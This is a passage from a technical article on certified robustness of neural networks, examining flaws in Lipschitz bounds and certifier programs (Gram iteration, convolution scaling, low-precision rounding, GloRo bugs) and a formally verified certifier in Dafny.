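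Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. After n replacements, the program takes the Frobenius norm and then its 2^n-th root. In terms of the singular values s_1, …, s_d of the original matrix, the result is

(s_1^p + … + s_d^p)^(1/p), with p = 2^(n+1).

The two methods give the following estimates for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose norm is 1.6180. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 0).

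| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.7321 |
| 1 | 1.5811 | 1.6266 |
| 2 | 1.6172 | 1.6181 |
| 3 | 1.6180 | 1.6180 |

Gram iteration gives a valid upper bound whenever it stops, but stopping early makes the certified radii smaller than necessary. The bound is loosest for orthogonal matrices, because all their singular values are equal. For an orthogonal matrix with 1,024 rows, whose spectral norm is 1, the bound is 32 at the start, 1.114 after five steps and 1.0034 after ten. Over 20 such layers, ten steps per layer would overstate L by about 7%, and twelve steps by 1.7%.

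The numbers also grow so quickly that after ten steps a singular value of 10 has become 10^1024, far beyond the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. A program therefore has to scale the matrix down at each step and undo the scaling at the end, or the result might not be an upper bound.

### A convolution factor that is only an average

Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling of convolutional layers does not give a strict bound. A 3 by 3 convolution uses each pixel value up to nine times, once for each kernel position that covers it. If W is the kernel written as a matrix with one row per output channel, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most √9 · ‖W‖, or 3‖W‖.

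The convolution uses values at the edge of the image fewer times than those in the interior, because part of the kernel lies over the zero padding. Serrurier and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum of nine uses with the average. For an image of n by n pixels, this changes the factor from 3 to (3n − 2)/n, which is 2.9375 when n is 32. The average is too low for images whose large values are near the centre.

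A kernel with nine equal weights shows that the error can occur. After division by 2.9375‖W‖, each weight is 0.1135. On a 32 by 32 image, the norm of the layer is then

0.1135 · (1 + 2 cos(π/33))² = 1.015,

so the supposedly 1-Lipschitz layer stretches some images by 1.5%.

The strict factor limits how large the error can be. One of their networks for handwritten digits has two 3 by 3 convolutions, on grids of 28 by 28 and 14 by 14, with Lipschitz constants of at most 84/82 = 1.024 and 42/40 = 1.05. If all the other layers are 1-Lipschitz, dividing the reported radii by the product of these bounds, 1.076, makes the radii valid. Deeper networks need a larger correction, especially if they have convolutions on small grids. On a 4 by 4 grid, a single layer could contribute a factor of 1.2.

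The certificates of these convolutional networks are therefore unproven without a correction, but many are probably true. Most kernels stretch images much less than the bound allows. For example, a kernel with a single non-zero weight has a Lipschitz constant equal to its norm, so dividing by 2.9375‖W‖ makes the layer's Lipschitz constant almost three times smaller than necessary. Serrurier and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy under attack, which does not depend on the certificates.

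### Orthogonal matrices in low precision

Hu and colleagues can use K = 1 as LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound only if every weight matrix is exactly orthogonal. Their correction after each pass through the data should remove most of the error from truncating the exponential series.

Rounding is harder to assess because Hu and colleagues do not state what precision they use to compute certificates and do not bound how far the trained matrices are from orthogonal. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with relative rounding errors of up to 0.4%.

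By a rough calculation, rounding the entries of a large random orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 should raise its spectral norm by about 0.2%. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks multiplies by two such matrices per block, so the product of the norms could reach 1.002^64 ≈ 1.14. The network's true Lipschitz constant would probably be much closer to 1, but the layer-by-layer proof would only establish K = 1.14. With weights stored in the common 32-bit format, the product would exceed 1 by about 0.0002%.

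The scores also need enough precision. If the score vector is 1-Lipschitz, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20, but adjacent bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart.

Strictly speaking, the certificate depends only on the finished weights and on how the program evaluates the network, although Brau and colleagues warn about the arithmetic of the whole training process. Anyone who has the weights can check the matrices by computing an upper bound on each norm and using the product of these bounds as K.

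### Faults in the GloRo program

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo, the training method with an extra class for abstaining. They found two programming errors, which they reported to the developers, and a rounding problem.

One error was in power iteration. The program rescales the vector to length 1 after each step, and it first adds 10^−9 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but if a layer's weights are tiny, the vector may be shorter than 10^−9, which leaves the rescaled vector much too short. In a small example with a true constant of 0.00002, the program computed 0.0000189, which makes the radii 6% too large.

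The effect can be far worse in a deliberately altered network. Tobler and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits, with no defence against attacks, to 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the classifier's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the program's estimate of the constant became very small. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 1,318 test images, or 13.2%, were robust at that radius.

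The other error was in how the program handled ties. To decide whether to abstain, the program compares the highest score with the scores of the rival classes. It should exclude only the predicted class from the rivals, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the program certified the input at every radius, although an input with tied scores is on the decision boundary and has a radius of zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on three image datasets.

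Rounding also causes problems when weights are extremely small, because the computed Lipschitz constant can become exactly zero. The program then certifies every input at every radius. Tobler and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein on attacks that exploit floating-point arithmetic in certifiers. Rounding is generally most dangerous when a margin barely exceeds the required value, because a tiny error can decide whether the program certifies the input.

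### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Their specification is that the program certifies an output only if no perturbation within the stated radius changes the prediction.

The program uses the multi-class certificate with a separate bound L_yi for each pair of classes, computed as in the sharper version by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

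Every step is exact or errs on the safe side. The program stores numbers as exact fractions and bounds the spectral norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places at each step, then adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots by repeatedly replacing a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. If the first guess is too high, no later one is too low. For √2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142157, while the true value is about 1.4142136. The proof assumes a few standard facts, such as that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

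The table compares the verified program with the original GloRo program on the same networks. The times are for computing the Lipschitz bounds on a laptop, which only has to be done once per network.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | CRA, verified | CRA, original | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| FashionMNIST | 12 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
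| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

After that, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The two programs give almost the same results, so the faults seem to matter little for networks trained normally. They matter more when an attacker can supply the network or choose the input. Tobler and colleagues consider the original program good enough for training, but recommend a verified one for certifying safety-critical systems.

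Their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the constants that layers usually add). This partly explains why its CRA on CIFAR-10 is only 36%, compared with 82% for the best LipNeXt at the same radius. Adding biases should be simple, and it may be possible to extend the certifier to convolutions.

The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. A bound on the rounding error would close this gap. Suppose that every computed score is within η of its exact value, at the original input and at every perturbed one. Rounding can then change the gap between two scores by up to 2η at each of the two inputs, so the certified radius becomes

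the minimum over i ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_i(x) − 4η) / L_yi,

where f_y(x) and f_i(x) are the computed scores. For a gap of 0.7 and a constant of √2, an η of 0.001 lowers the radius from 0.495 to 0.492. The difficulty is proving a value of η that holds for every input in the ball.

### What to report with a certificate

An attack that changes a prediction within the certified radius proves that the certifier is unsound, but no attack can prove it sound. For others to judge a certificate, its publishers need to state:

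- the radius, the norm and the scale of the input values. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before the first layer, for example, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels is four times as large;
- the bound on L, how they computed it, and whether the method guarantees an upper bound or only an estimate;
- which functions the bound covers (the whole score vector, each score or each difference between scores), since this determines the divisor;
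- the number format of the finished weights and of the calculation, and how much they allowed for rounding;
- the failure probability, if the method relies on random samples;
- which parts of the program have a machine-checked proof, and what that proof assumes.
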